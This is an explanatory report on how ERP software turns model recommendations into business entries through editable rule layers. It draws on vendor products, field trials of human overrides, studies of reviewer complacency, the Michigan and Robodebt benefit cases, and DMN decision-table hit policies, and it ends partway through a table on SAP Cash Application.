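# Rule layers over machine-learned recommendations and the risks of writing decisions into business systems without review

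## How a model's recommendation becomes an entry in a company's records

A transaction system is the software that holds a business's binding records, such as its orders, invoices, payments and stock. The broadest kind is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps purchasing, sales, warehousing and accounting in one linked set of records and whose largest suppliers include SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Companies have long automated some of the work in these systems, and they increasingly let software act on machine-learned predictions too. A model recommends an action, a set of editable rules turns the recommendation into a decision, and the software enters the decision in the transaction system. A person sometimes checks the case before the entry is made, but without that check an order can reach the supplier before anyone at the company knows about it.

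### What an entry commits

An entry in a transaction system matters more than a figure in a spreadsheet because other people and other software act on it. For example, a purchase order counts as an offer to buy in most legal systems. Once the supplier accepts, the company has a contract and must take the goods and pay for them or negotiate its way out. The company's planning software also counts the goods as on their way, and its cash forecast includes the payment.

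Posting a supplier's invoice means entering it in the ledger, which changes the accounts to show a debt to the supplier and a matching expense or addition to stock. Tax returns and annual accounts are based on these entries, so accountants normally correct a posted entry by adding a second one that cancels it, and leave both visible.

ERP software keeps drafts apart from live documents. A draft invoice commits the company to nothing, so how far a company has automated its work often depends on whether the software writes drafts or live documents. In its *FAQ for Payables Agent*, Microsoft promises that its invoice-handling software for Business Central, an ERP product for smaller firms, creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

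### From prediction to write-back

A hypothetical distributor restocks its warehouses from many suppliers. Its model uses past sales and current stock to forecast that one warehouse will run out of a certain valve in nine days, and proposes buying 100. This is only a recommendation, and nobody has decided to buy anything yet. The model also produces a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be right. The forecast can be wrong because the stock count was wrong, or because one large sale last month looked like growing demand. The score can also be wrong, independently of the forecast. A poor forecast with a score of 0.97 is more dangerous than the same forecast with a score of 0.60, because the rules in the next step rely on the score.

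Those rules make up the rule layer, which staff can edit without retraining the model. One rule might place the order if the score is at least 0.95, the value is under €5,000 and the supplier is on the approved list, and otherwise send the case to a buyer. The checks can cover much more. Aera Technology sells software for automating business decisions, and its *Aera Expands the Frontier of Enterprise Decision Intelligence* lists approval thresholds, payment terms and regional variations among the policies the software applies before a decision takes effect. A rule can be wrong from the start or go out of date, for example if a supplier on the approved list stops delivering on time. A bad rule spoils every order that meets its conditions, whereas a freak forecast may spoil only one.

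The rules determine whether the system acts on a recommendation, refuses it, or sends the case to a person. Cases sent to a person wait in a queue, and the product may sell out before the buyer reaches them. The buyer may also approve a bad order or refuse a good one. Stock levels also change between an overnight forecast and a ten o'clock approval the next morning, so a decision can be right when the software proposes it and wrong when it takes effect.

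The last step is the write-back, in which decision software creates or changes an entry in the transaction system. SAP's *ERP Automation at scale* recommends a separate layer of software that pulls data from the ERP system, passes it to a model, receives the recommendation and writes the decision back through the system's existing interfaces. A correct decision can still become a wrong entry. If the model recommends 100 valves but the supplier's catalogue counts in boxes of ten, the software may order 100 boxes. If the connection drops and the software sends the order again, the supplier may receive it twice.

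All four steps occur in a small Oracle product that repairs customer orders that failed to import. According to Oracle's *AI Agent* page on this Sales Order Correction Assistant, the software goes back seven days by default, reads the error messages and compares each faulty value with the company's master data (its reference lists of customers, items, addresses and the like). In Oracle's example, an order names the customer as "Computer Service Rentals", while the master list has "Computer Service and Rentals". If the match scores above 80%, the assistant puts the master value into the waiting order and runs the import again. If it scores below 80%, the assistant checks the customer's previous ten orders for frequent values before referring any case to a person. Oracle logs every correction so that staff can find it later, but nobody has to approve it first. According to Oracle's *AI* documentation,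 a second product, which turns customers' purchase orders into sales orders, can use the same assistant and the same 80% threshold.

This is sensible for a missing "and", but the assistant also corrects currencies, units of measure and warehouses, where a near match can mean something quite different. The share of correct matches among those with 80% confidence could also be higher or lower than 80%, and only a count of actual results would show what it is.

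### Three places for a person

A company can involve people in this sequence in three ways. In the first, the software supplies forecasts and suggestions, and the buyer decides what to do. Oracle's *AI Agentic App* notes for its Sales Order Command Center describe a similar arrangement, telling users to check the recommended actions for accuracy before applying them. In the second, the software prepares the complete order or invoice, which takes effect only when a person approves it. In the third, the system acts alone, within any legal limits on automated decisions. This produces an unreviewed write, which is a write-back that takes effect before anyone has looked at that case. People still write the rules and may check a sample later.

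Aera Technology publishes its own version of this division. In "decision support", or "human in the loop", the software provides insights and simulates scenarios, for instance to compare pricing strategies. In "decision augmentation", or "human on the loop", it recommends a specific action, such as a choice of supplier, which people can approve, adjust or override. In "decision automation", or "human out of the loop", it makes and executes decisions within predefined constraints, such as continuously adjusting delivery routes.

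Writers and vendors use the loop labels inconsistently. Many writers use "human on the loop" for someone who supervises a system that is already acting, whereas Aera uses it for someone who approves each action. SAP has a different set of three labels, ending in "human in command". A buyer comparing products would do better to ignore the labels and ask whether an entry can take effect before anyone has seen the case.

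Aera says its software generated and executed 25 million decisions in 2024, or about 68,000 a day, which suggests that the practice is in use outside the laboratory. That total could include recommendations that a person approved before the software carried them out, so it doesn't show how many decisions were written without review. Aera's customers set the arrangement separately for each type of decision, and confidence thresholds determine when a case goes to a person, so one company may well use all three arrangements at once.

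### How rules, models and agents came together

Rule engines, which came first, descend from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s and keep if-then rules apart from the rest of the code so that staff can change them. They apply a policy consistently, but estimates have to come from statistical models. Decades ago, lenders combined the two, taking a credit score from a model and a cut-off from policy. ERP suppliers later built trained models into everyday accounting products such as SAP Cash Application, which matches incoming payments to open invoices. In such products, the model makes one narrow prediction, and ordinary software handles everything that follows.

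Since 2025, the ERP suppliers have been adding agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, including tools that write to business systems. In a compliance brief, SAP (2026) distinguishes its Joule Agents from rule-based automation because they can work with variable inputs, and from standard machine-learning models because they go on to decide and execute in a loop.

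The range of actions AI agents can take in business software has grown quickly. In 2025 Microsoft planned to connect agents to its finance and supply-chain applications through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking language models to outside data and software. The early version had 13 tools, each for a specific business function. According to Microsoft's documentation, the replacement lets an agent create, change and delete records, fill in forms and press buttons, so it can do nearly anything a person could do on screen. The agent can do only what its security role allows, and the company using the software assigns that role.

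Agents are used alongside the older components. Aera Technology, for example, sells fixed-logic functions, machine-learning models and language-model agents in one product. But agents blur the boundaries between the four steps, since a single language model may read the policy, assess the case and call the tool that writes the entry. Aera tells customers that they can prompt and guide agents instead of coding decision rules. A coded rule gives the same answer to the same input every time, so a company that replaces one with a written instruction has to test whether the agent does too.

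### What the large suppliers offer in late 2026

SAP (2026) used the most sweeping language, announcing in October 2026 that "The Autonomous Enterprise has arrived". In the same announcement, however, one customer, the drug company Novartis, described a recently launched pilot of a sourcing assistant. Taylor (2026) wrote in *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action*, an article on SAP's own news site, that SAP was rolling out Joule Work, which takes instructions in ordinary language, to all its customers that month. Tredger (2026) reported in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* that the underlying platform, which combines agents with a predictive model for data in tables, was generally available by the end of the month.

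According to the compliance brief, SAP's agents are subject to the same authorisations and approval workflows as human users, and an agent working for someone can never hold more rights than that person. However, suppose a company lets its buyers place orders under €2,000 without a second signature. An agent with a buyer's rights could also place such orders unreviewed, and could place many more than the company had in mind when it set the limit for a person placing perhaps thirty a day. SAP's *Getting to Know Joule Agents*, a training page, adds that agents ask users to approve significant actions, but it does not specify which actions count as significant.

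Oracle's *AI Agent* page on the Autonomous Sourcing Assistant goes furthest in documenting a purchase that can run from end to end. The process starts with a requisition, an internal request to buy something. A policy document sets the eligible categories, the maximum amount per line, the bidding period and the minimum number of bids. Within those limits, one agent invites suppliers to bid, and another picks the winner and generates the purchase documents. Both stages go to a person for approval if the company has switched approvals on. Oracle advises making the owner of the negotiation the first approver, so that a human reviews what the agents have done. As Oracle describes the process, though, a company with approvals off could commit to a supplier and a price that no buyer had looked at.

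Microsoft's ready-made agents are more cautious. Braintree, a firm that sells Microsoft's software, reports in *Keeping the human in the finance loop* (2026) that the Payables Agent became generally available with an update that began rolling out on 8 May 2026. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes an agent that reads suppliers' emails and works out how a late delivery or changed quantity would affect stock and customer orders. The purchaser then decides whether to accept the change. The agent can also send follow-up emails without review, but this option is off by default. At Farmlands, a New Zealand farmers' cooperative, the agent summarises the changes suppliers request and staff approve them. Microsoft expects this to save the team about 20 hours a week.

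These safeguards apply only to those particular agents, however. A customer that builds its own agent on Microsoft's finance and supply-chain applications, and gives it a role that can confirm orders, has to add its own safeguards. Writing about the Payables Agent, Braintree describes switching on a suggestion feature as a low-risk productivity decision, but letting an agent prepare invoices for approval as a decision about financial control.

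### The distributor's figures

Some arithmetic helps in comparing the arrangements. The distributor is invented, and so are all of its figures.

| Invented starting figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Purchase-order recommendations per day | 2,000 |
| Average value of an order | €1,500 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong | 3% |
| Average cost of a wrong order | €400 |
| Cost of reviewing one recommendation | €6 |
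| Share of errors that a reviewer catches | 60% |

The recommendations come to €3 million of purchases a day, and 60 of them are wrong. A wrong order usually costs the distributor much less than its €1,500 value, because the goods still have some use and the distributor pays only for returns, extra storage or a rushed replacement.

Without review, the 60 wrong orders cost €24,000 a day. If a person has to approve every order, the reviews cost €12,000 a day. Reviewers catch 36 of the errors, and the 24 they miss cost another €9,600, for a total of €21,600. (This assumes that an error costs nothing once a reviewer has caught it, and that reviewers never turn down a good order.) Full review therefore saves €2,400 a day, a tenth of the cost of having none. This saving depends on reviewers catching 60% of the errors. If they caught only half, they would prevent €12,000 of losses a day at a cost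 of €12,000, and the distributor would gain nothing.

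## What human review catches and what it misses

The distributor's calculations depend on guesses that its buyers catch 60% of the wrong orders and never refuse a good one. Few companies have measured either figure. But a handful of retailers have let researchers run trials in which the company applied its staff's changes to a machine's proposals in some places and ignored them in others. These trials come closest to showing what a business would lose if it removed human review.

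### Overrides on trial

An override is a person's change to, or rejection of, what the model or rules proposed. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides at a US car-parts retailer in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020). The retailer's software forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged slow sellers for removal from the shelves. Buyers rejected more than half of the flags. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for more than 30,000 products over 12 months.

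The buyers' overrides cut profitability by 5.77% overall. The buyers did badly with mature and declining products, which made up most of the range, but their overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. A new part has no sales history for a model to learn from, but the buyers had contacts at the manufacturers who could tell them how it was selling to car dealers, which handle replacements while a car is under warranty. The trial covered only products that the software recommended dropping, so it doesn't measure how buyers would do with other recommendations.

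A later trial had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele let 24 merchants at a spare-parts chain adjust the demand forecast before an algorithm used it to set stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher on average than with automation alone. One plausible reason for the difference is that these merchants corrected an input they might know something about and left the stock calculation to the software.

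Kesavan and colleagues sorted 17,476 products into ten groups by the margin each had earned the year before. The two groups with the highest margins supplied 97% of the total gain from the merchants' adjustments, while in three of the lower groups the adjustments reduced profit. The merchants changed the forecasts for about four in five established products, whether the margin was high or low. Since the company already knew last year's margins, it could have asked them to review only the fifth of products with the highest margins and kept almost all of the gain.

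*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger trials at Zalando, the European online fashion retailer, where three of the four authors work. An algorithm sets the discounts by default. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can override it, but only by cutting a price further. Before the trials, the researchers ranked the overrides by comparing the forecast profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price.

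The first trial covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. It blocked only the half of the overrides with the worse forecasts, in randomly chosen groups of products, without telling the managers. The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries, lasted 13 days, and blocked every override in the chosen groups.

| Effect of blocking overrides | First trial: overrides with poor forecasts | Second trial: items with an override | Second trial: whole range |
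|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% | −0.3% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | no clear change |
| Profit | +237% | no clear change | no clear change |

The 237% is so large partly because the items were earning so little. When the researchers split them into two halves by forecast, one half would have made a loss on average. The second trial is a better guide to what would happen if Zalando removed its managers altogether, and in that trial the good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. Blocking the better half of the overrides cut profit on those items by 32%, while blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit by about 10%, though that increase could easily be due to chance.

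Much of the managers' trouble came from setting the same discount for a product in every country, while the algorithm could set a different one for each. The managers did know about fashion trends that had not yet reached the sales data. Zalando already had the margin forecast, so it could use that to screen overrides, much as a rule layer screens recommendations. But both trials ended after about two weeks, before the company could know how much it would get for the clothes that higher prices had left unsold.

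*How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, by Jen Choi and three co-authors in FM magazine, gives the most useful figures for a rough catch rate. It covers one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode the stocking model in 48% of decisions. In 38% of all decisions, they made an override that they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left alone a recommendation that they might have improved. That leaves about ten good overrides in every hundred decisions and about as many missed chances, so the managers caught at best half of the model's mistakes, which is also the rate at which full review stops paying for the distributor.

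The same managers made nearly four bad overrides for each good one, and the distributor's estimate left out such mistakes. If its buyers wrongly refused 2% of the 1,940 good orders each day, they would turn away about 39 orders. If each refusal cost €62 in lost sales, the losses would cancel out the €2,400 a day that review was supposed to save.

### Habit, pressure and what the model learns

Reviewers sometimes override a model for reasons that have little to do with the case they are reviewing. At the retailer that Choi and her co-authors studied, some stores belonged to independent owners, who were careful with cash and suspected the model of being a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model, they reduced stock 7% of the time for company-owned stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out products that would probably have sold.

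In 2008 the fashion chain Zara tested a system that recommended clearance prices, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two pilot countries. After the wider launch, country managers could still override the system. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that in the winter sales of 2010 managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% where a franchise did.

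Before the system was introduced, managers marked a line down whenever it looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. The system was designed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Its median recommendation was no further markdown that week, while the managers' median markdown was about 20%. Managers who more often deviated from its recommendations earned less revenue, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, although managers in difficult markets may also have had more reason to deviate.

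Workload also affected how often managers deviated from the system's recommendations. Where Zara owned the shops, each extra price category to be set raised the chance of a deviation by 2.6 percentage points, as managers fell back on the old rule. Franchise managers deviated slightly less as the number of prices grew.

Zara then changed the screen to show managers their revenue relative to the value of their opening stock, but this made no clear difference. A year later Zara added each manager's figure from the previous year for comparison, and franchise managers' adherence rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of managers at Zara's own stores. Adherence rose most among those who had overridden the system most.

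*Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* tested a different approach at an aluminium seller. The researchers modelled each salesperson's past pricing and showed that salesperson the model's price in real time. Profit rose, even though the model had no information about what the salesperson had just heard from the customer. The salespeople seem to have gained from being held to their own usual standard on days when they might have strayed from it.

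An override can also change what a model does next. If a manager cuts a price from €50 to €40, the model receives data on how many units sell at €40 but not on how many would have sold at €50. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarises a paper on this effect by Liting Chen, Maxime Cohen, Sentao Miao and Yining Wang. Early overrides can help by giving the model results it would not have produced itself, while later ones are most valuable when they correct an error. A manager and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, but only if the manager's judgement differs enough from the algorithm's output to add information and is not too biased. A company that removes review may therefore lose some of the variety in its training data as well as the corrections.

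### Why approvers agree too easily

The retail managers interfered too much. They were specialists with their own views, and they chose where to step in. A buyer approving a queue of finished orders is in a different position, and the usual mistake there is to agree too readily.

Psychologists call one cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer and look less hard for evidence against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several examples. In a 1999 study, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have reached themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them a wrong answer. Deference doesn't always last, though. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool when it was introduced, then gradually returned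 to their old habits, much as Zara's managers did.

The number of orders makes review harder. At €36 an hour, the distributor's €6 buys ten minutes of a buyer's time, and spending ten minutes on each of 2,000 orders would take about 42 people a full day. With ten people, each order gets less than two and a half minutes, even if the buyers do nothing else. About 97 of every 100 orders they open will be fine. Under those conditions, they are unlikely to still catch 60% of the errors.

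Some users give up on review when there is too much of it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set actions to run automatically, since approving them individually could mean hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. People also click through warnings meant to stop their own mistakes, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 before sending a vastly oversized sell order.

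Reviewers may relax even if they keep reading every case. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that programmers reviewing code changes written by AI agents approved them more often as they gained experience, with the approval rate rising by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of their experience. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of changes written by people fell, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise either. The rise also followed each reviewer's experience much more closely than the calendar, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to the agents improving. Some of it may be earned trust, since someone who has found little wrong in fifty changes has reason to expect little wrong in the next. But that trust doesn't help reviewers catch the rare bad case, which can look just like the others.

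Approving decisions in batches barely counts as reviewing each one. At Zalando, a second set of managers approves the category managers' price changes in groups that can contain thousands of products. According to Huelden and colleagues, these managers check only whether the overall discount level suits the country's business targets. That is a sensible check on the total, but it would not catch a single absurd price. The distributor would have the same problem if a buyer approved the day's 2,000 orders by looking at the €3 million total, because ordering 100 boxes of valves instead of 100 valves would hardly change it.

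Finally, reviewers lose the skill that makes their review useful. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem for industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Someone who only watches gets little practice, yet handling an unusual failure takes more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. A buyer who has placed orders for fifteen years may notice that a quantity looks odd for the season, but a new buyer who has only approved the software's orders may not know what is normal.

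*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the machine's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. A missed error can prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. The paper also suggests rotating people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work, which maintains their skill and attention. Planted errors would give the distributor its own figure to replace the invented 60%, provided that the software removed the false orders before they reached a supplier.

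### People checking agents in experiments

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies that tested whether a better display helps people correct the mistakes of an agent that operates a computer for someone. When the screen listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects on the result. The researchers then built a display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. In a company, reviewers using such a display would clear their queue sooner and report that all was well, while about as many errors got through.

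Giving reviewers the relevant evidence seems to matter more than how it is laid out. In the approval experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), providing that evidence accounted for most of the drop in unsafe approvals. For a purchase order, that would mean showing the latest stock count, the recent sales and the supplier's pack size next to the proposed quantity, so that the buyer does not have to open three other screens to find them.

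It is uncertain how far such results apply to a purchasing department. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Laboratory participants know they are being tested, which may sharpen their attention, but they cannot ring the supplier and don't have years of experience with the products. The field trials avoid these problems, but they tested retail specialists who adjusted prices and stock. Nobody has yet published a comparable trial of clerks approving invoices or orders.

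### Michigan's fraud findings

Two governments went further and removed human review from decisions about people's money. Their systems used fixed rules and data matching, not a learned model, so these cases are evidence about the effects of missing review but not about how often machine-learned predictions are wrong.

In late 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that processed benefit claims and looked for fraud. A state report described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). In many cases the system found fraud and set the penalty, while in others it flagged the claim and a staff member took part in the decision. The agency stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases, so the automated decisions can be compared with those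 that involved staff.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. These totals exclude 4,955 cases that claimants had already appealed.

News reports and later accounts often put the automated system's error rate at 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review in 2016, in which the state looked at 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure is better because it covers every fully automated finding that had not gone to appeal.

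The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that the investigators prevented many false accusations. It doesn't measure their effect precisely, because the agency did not choose at random which cases they saw, and those cases may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. In most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat, so a reversal does not always mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. Intent is hard to establish by comparing two sets of records, which may be one reason the computer did so badly on its own.

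Investigators let through thousands of fraud findings that the agency later withdrew. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency on cases with some staff involvement, shows why. In 72% of the reversals, the original decision had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaged over the quarter, those wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have been working while on benefits.

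A member of staff who checks that sum against the employer's quarterly report will find it correct. The mistake was in the rule, and the staff were applying the same rule to the same data. They needed other information to catch it, such as a weekly breakdown from the employer or a conversation with the claimant. In a further 15% of the reversals, the agency changed its decision after reaching the claimant and learning something new. The distributor's buyers have the same problem if they check an order only against the wrong stock count that the model used.

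*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes accused claimants who lost wages, homes and vehicles in the meantime, and some who went bankrupt. When the agency finished its review in 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, more than eight years after the automated findings had stopped, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

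### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia made a similar mistake with welfare payments. The scheme known as Robodebt began in the 2015–16 federal budget. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* explains how the scheme compared a person's annual income in tax office records with the income they had declared to the welfare agency each fortnight. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the year, and a discrepancy could lead to a demand for repayment. A person who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when out of work. It was then largely up to that person to prove that the debt did not exist.

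A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It found that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and had broken the income rules in social security law, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The commissioner found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in the online phase of the scheme, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). If the data were wrong, or the software applied them wrongly, the debt notice went out without review. The Commission's report also describes the work of compliance officers, who investigate cases, check discrepancies and contact the people concerned. An officer who rang a person's former employer could have found out when that person had worked.

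But an officer who only checked the software's arithmetic would have approved the debts, as many of Michigan's staff did. The averaging was unlawful in every case where it replaced the real fortnightly income, so someone had to question the rule itself. Reviewing cases one by one was a slow way to discover the problem. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero.

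The Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, has a chapter on the economic costs, including the unrealistic savings projections and the cost of the settlement and the inquiries. While the scheme was running, a false debt that someone paid looked like money recovered, so the accounts gave little sign that anything was wrong. The distributor would at least find the surplus valves in its warehouse. If its software wrongly refused customers' refunds, it would have no such warning, because each mistake would save it money until the customers complained or left.

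## Writing the rules that turn scores into actions

A rule layer over a learned model can apply a bad rule to case after case, as the systems in Michigan and Australia did. A company therefore needs to know how its rules combine, how to tell when one is faulty, and who can change them.

Companies often write these rules as a decision table, in which each row is one rule. Some columns hold conditions, such as a minimum score or a maximum value, and another holds the action. A row matches an order when all its conditions are true, and a dash in a cell means any value matches. Staff who can't program can read such a table and, with some practice, write one.

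The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry body for software standards, publishes Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard for these tables. It includes a diagram that shows which data and earlier decisions feed into each decision, and a language for writing conditions precisely enough for software to run them. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) dates the first version to 2015 and the latest formal one, 1.5, to August 2024. Companies can move DMN rules between products in a common file format, although products differ in which parts of the standard they support.

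### Calling a model from the rules

A DMN diagram can include a predictive model alongside the decision tables. The model is usually a file in PMML, a standard format for models trained elsewhere. One node in the diagram identifies the file and lists the model's inputs. A decision node sends those inputs, such as current stock and recent sales, to the model and gets back a prediction. A decision table can then use the prediction as another column, alongside order value and supplier status.

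Silver (2019), in *DMN, Meet Machine Learning*, describes a mobile phone company that uses one model to predict whether a customer is about to leave and another to suggest offers that might keep them. The final decision takes account of the customer's value and the cost of each offer, and staff can read its logic even though they can't read the models. The distributor's table, though, would show only that the software ordered the valves because the score was above the threshold, not why the score was so high.

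Sometimes staff can read the model too. Silver converted the first model, a decision tree, into a table of 21 rules. Reading the table suggested that a customer's total charges might be more useful than separate figures for day, evening and night. A new tree that used the total needed ten rules and got 173 of 194 test cases right, up from 166. The gain in accuracy is small, but the shorter table is much easier to check.

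Apache KIE's *Pragmatic AI*, a guide to the open-source rule engine Drools, gives a simpler example, in which a fictitious bank decides whether to refund a disputed card charge without investigating. At first, hand-written tables give the cardholder and the dispute a risk rating each, and the bank refunds the money if the two ratings add up to less than 5. A customer rated 2 who disputes a $40 charge, rated 1, gets an automatic refund. The bank then replaces the tables with models trained on past disputes but keeps the threshold.

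Red Hat's *Credit card fraud dispute use case* builds a version with a single small model that rates risk from 1 to 5, and supplies four test cases. A disputed charge of 1,000 is refunded automatically with a threshold of 5 but not with a threshold of 4. All four tests use the same cardholder, and the model behaves oddly elsewhere. For one group of cardholders, it rates a disputed charge of 151 as risk 4 and a charge of 152 as risk 3. With a threshold of 4, the bank would refund the larger amount automatically and investigate the smaller one. Each of those ratings depends on a single training record, yet the model file gives both a confidence of 1.0. This is only teaching material, but a real bank couldn't find a problem like this by proofreading its threshold rule, because the rule is correct.

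### When several rules match

Suppose the distributor sets its threshold at 0.975 (the next section covers how to choose it). Rule A writes any order with a score of at least 0.975 and a value of at most €5,000. Rule B sends any order from a new supplier to a buyer. A €3,000 order from a new supplier scores 0.98, so it matches both rules.

A DMN table's "hit policy" settles such conflicts. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation 1.2* defines seven hit policies, of which these five matter most here.

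| Hit policy | What happens when several rules match | Result for the €3,000 order |
|---|---|---|
| First | The highest matching row wins | The software writes the order if A is above B; a buyer gets it if B is above A |
| Unique | The table is faulty, because its rules must not overlap | No valid result |
| Priority | The action ranked highest in a separate list wins | A buyer gets the order if the list ranks "buyer" above "write", whatever the order of the rows |
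| Any | The rules must all give the same action | No valid result, because A and B disagree |
| Collect | The table returns every matching action | Both "write" and "buyer", so other software has to choose |

First is common because it always produces an answer, but OMG advises against it. The table's meaning depends on the order of its rows, which makes it hard to check by hand. At the distributor, sorting the rows alphabetically to tidy them up could cause orders that used to go to a buyer to be sent out instead. *Choosing the DMN hit policy*, a guide from the process-automation software maker Camunda, describes First as useful where a company has a few absolute rules, such as never accepting a customer on the blocklist, but Camunda has found such tables more error-prone than they look.

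Unique is the default hit policy. Software can check a Unique table for overlapping rules before any order arrives, by comparing the rules column by column. Rules A and B overlap because both could apply to a small, high-scoring order from a new supplier. If nobody runs the check, the result depends on the product. In Camunda's *Hit policy*, two matches count as a violation, while in Sitecore's *Applying a hit policy to a decision table*, all the rules fail. Neither table would return a valid instruction to write the order, and the surrounding software might then queue the order for a buyer or drop it.

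The distributor can remove the overlap by limiting rule A to established suppliers. It also has to cover the orders that neither rule mentions:

| Supplier | Score | Value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | – | – | Send to a buyer |
| Established | At least 0.975 | Up to €5,000 | Write the order |
| Established | At least 0.975 | Over €5,000 | Send to a buyer |
| Established | Under 0.975 | – | Send to a buyer |

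Under Priority, the rows can stay as they were, and the result depends on how the outputs are ranked. A loan example in OMG's standard ranks "decline" above "refer" and "refer" above "accept", so the most cautious rule applies. *Semantic DMN* (2018), a formal study of the standard, leaves out First, partly because Priority can reproduce it. Not every product offers Priority. Camunda doesn't, and suggests using Collect and adding code to choose among the results.

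Unique is the best choice for the distributor if its software checks for overlaps every time someone edits the table. Otherwise Priority is safer, with "buyer" ranked above "write". A forgotten overlap would then lead to a review costing €6, whereas in a First table it could lead to a wrong order costing €400.

Some products fix the ranking of rules. The payments company Stripe lets businesses write rules that use its machine-learned fraud scores. Stripe's *Rules reference* ranks rules that allow a payment first, then rules that block it, then rules that send it for review. In Stripe's example, a business allows US payments with normal risk and blocks payments over $1,000, so a US payment of $1,500 with normal risk goes through. With this ranking, the distributor's rule A would always override rule B. Stripe also charges the customer before putting a payment in the review queue, so a business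 that wants a person to look before money moves can't rely on review rules.

### How SAP Cash Application divides the work

SAP Cash Application puts rules before and after a model. When a customer pays, the bank statement may include an invoice number or only a name and an amount. Someone then has to work out which open invoices the payment settles, a task accountants call clearing.

SAP's *Defining Rule-Based Clearing* says that the public cloud edition of SAP's ERP software sends a payment to the model only if two sets of ordinary rules have failed to handle it. Posting rules, which SAP defines and customers cannot change, search the text that came with the payment for details such as a document number. If they find no match, the software tries processing rules, which the customer's accounting staff write.

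The model learns from the company's past clearing, including matches that staff made by hand, and regular retraining keeps it current as customers change how they pay. One version of the product works with SAP's contract accounting software, which suits businesses such as utilities that bill very many customers. SAP says this version locks each leftover payment while the model is working on it, so an accountant can't change it at the same time. If the model's proposals can't be retrieved, staff can release the payments for manual work using a job described in SAP's *Step 5*.

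Each proposed match comes with a confidence score. In the standard version, a setting called Target Accuracy for Proposal determines how high the score must be before an accountant sees the match. Target Auto-Clear Accuracy determines when the software can post the match without human approval, provided the company has also ticked a box for automatic posting. SAP shows an example with the auto-clear setting at 100%, which it says limits automatic posting to cases where the system is absolutely sure, though even those matches can be wrong.

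The contract accounting version also checks whether a proposed match can clear an open item. SAP illustrates this check with levels of 50%, 70% and 90%.

| Model's score | Without the further check | With the further check |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | The software ignores the match | The software ignores the match |
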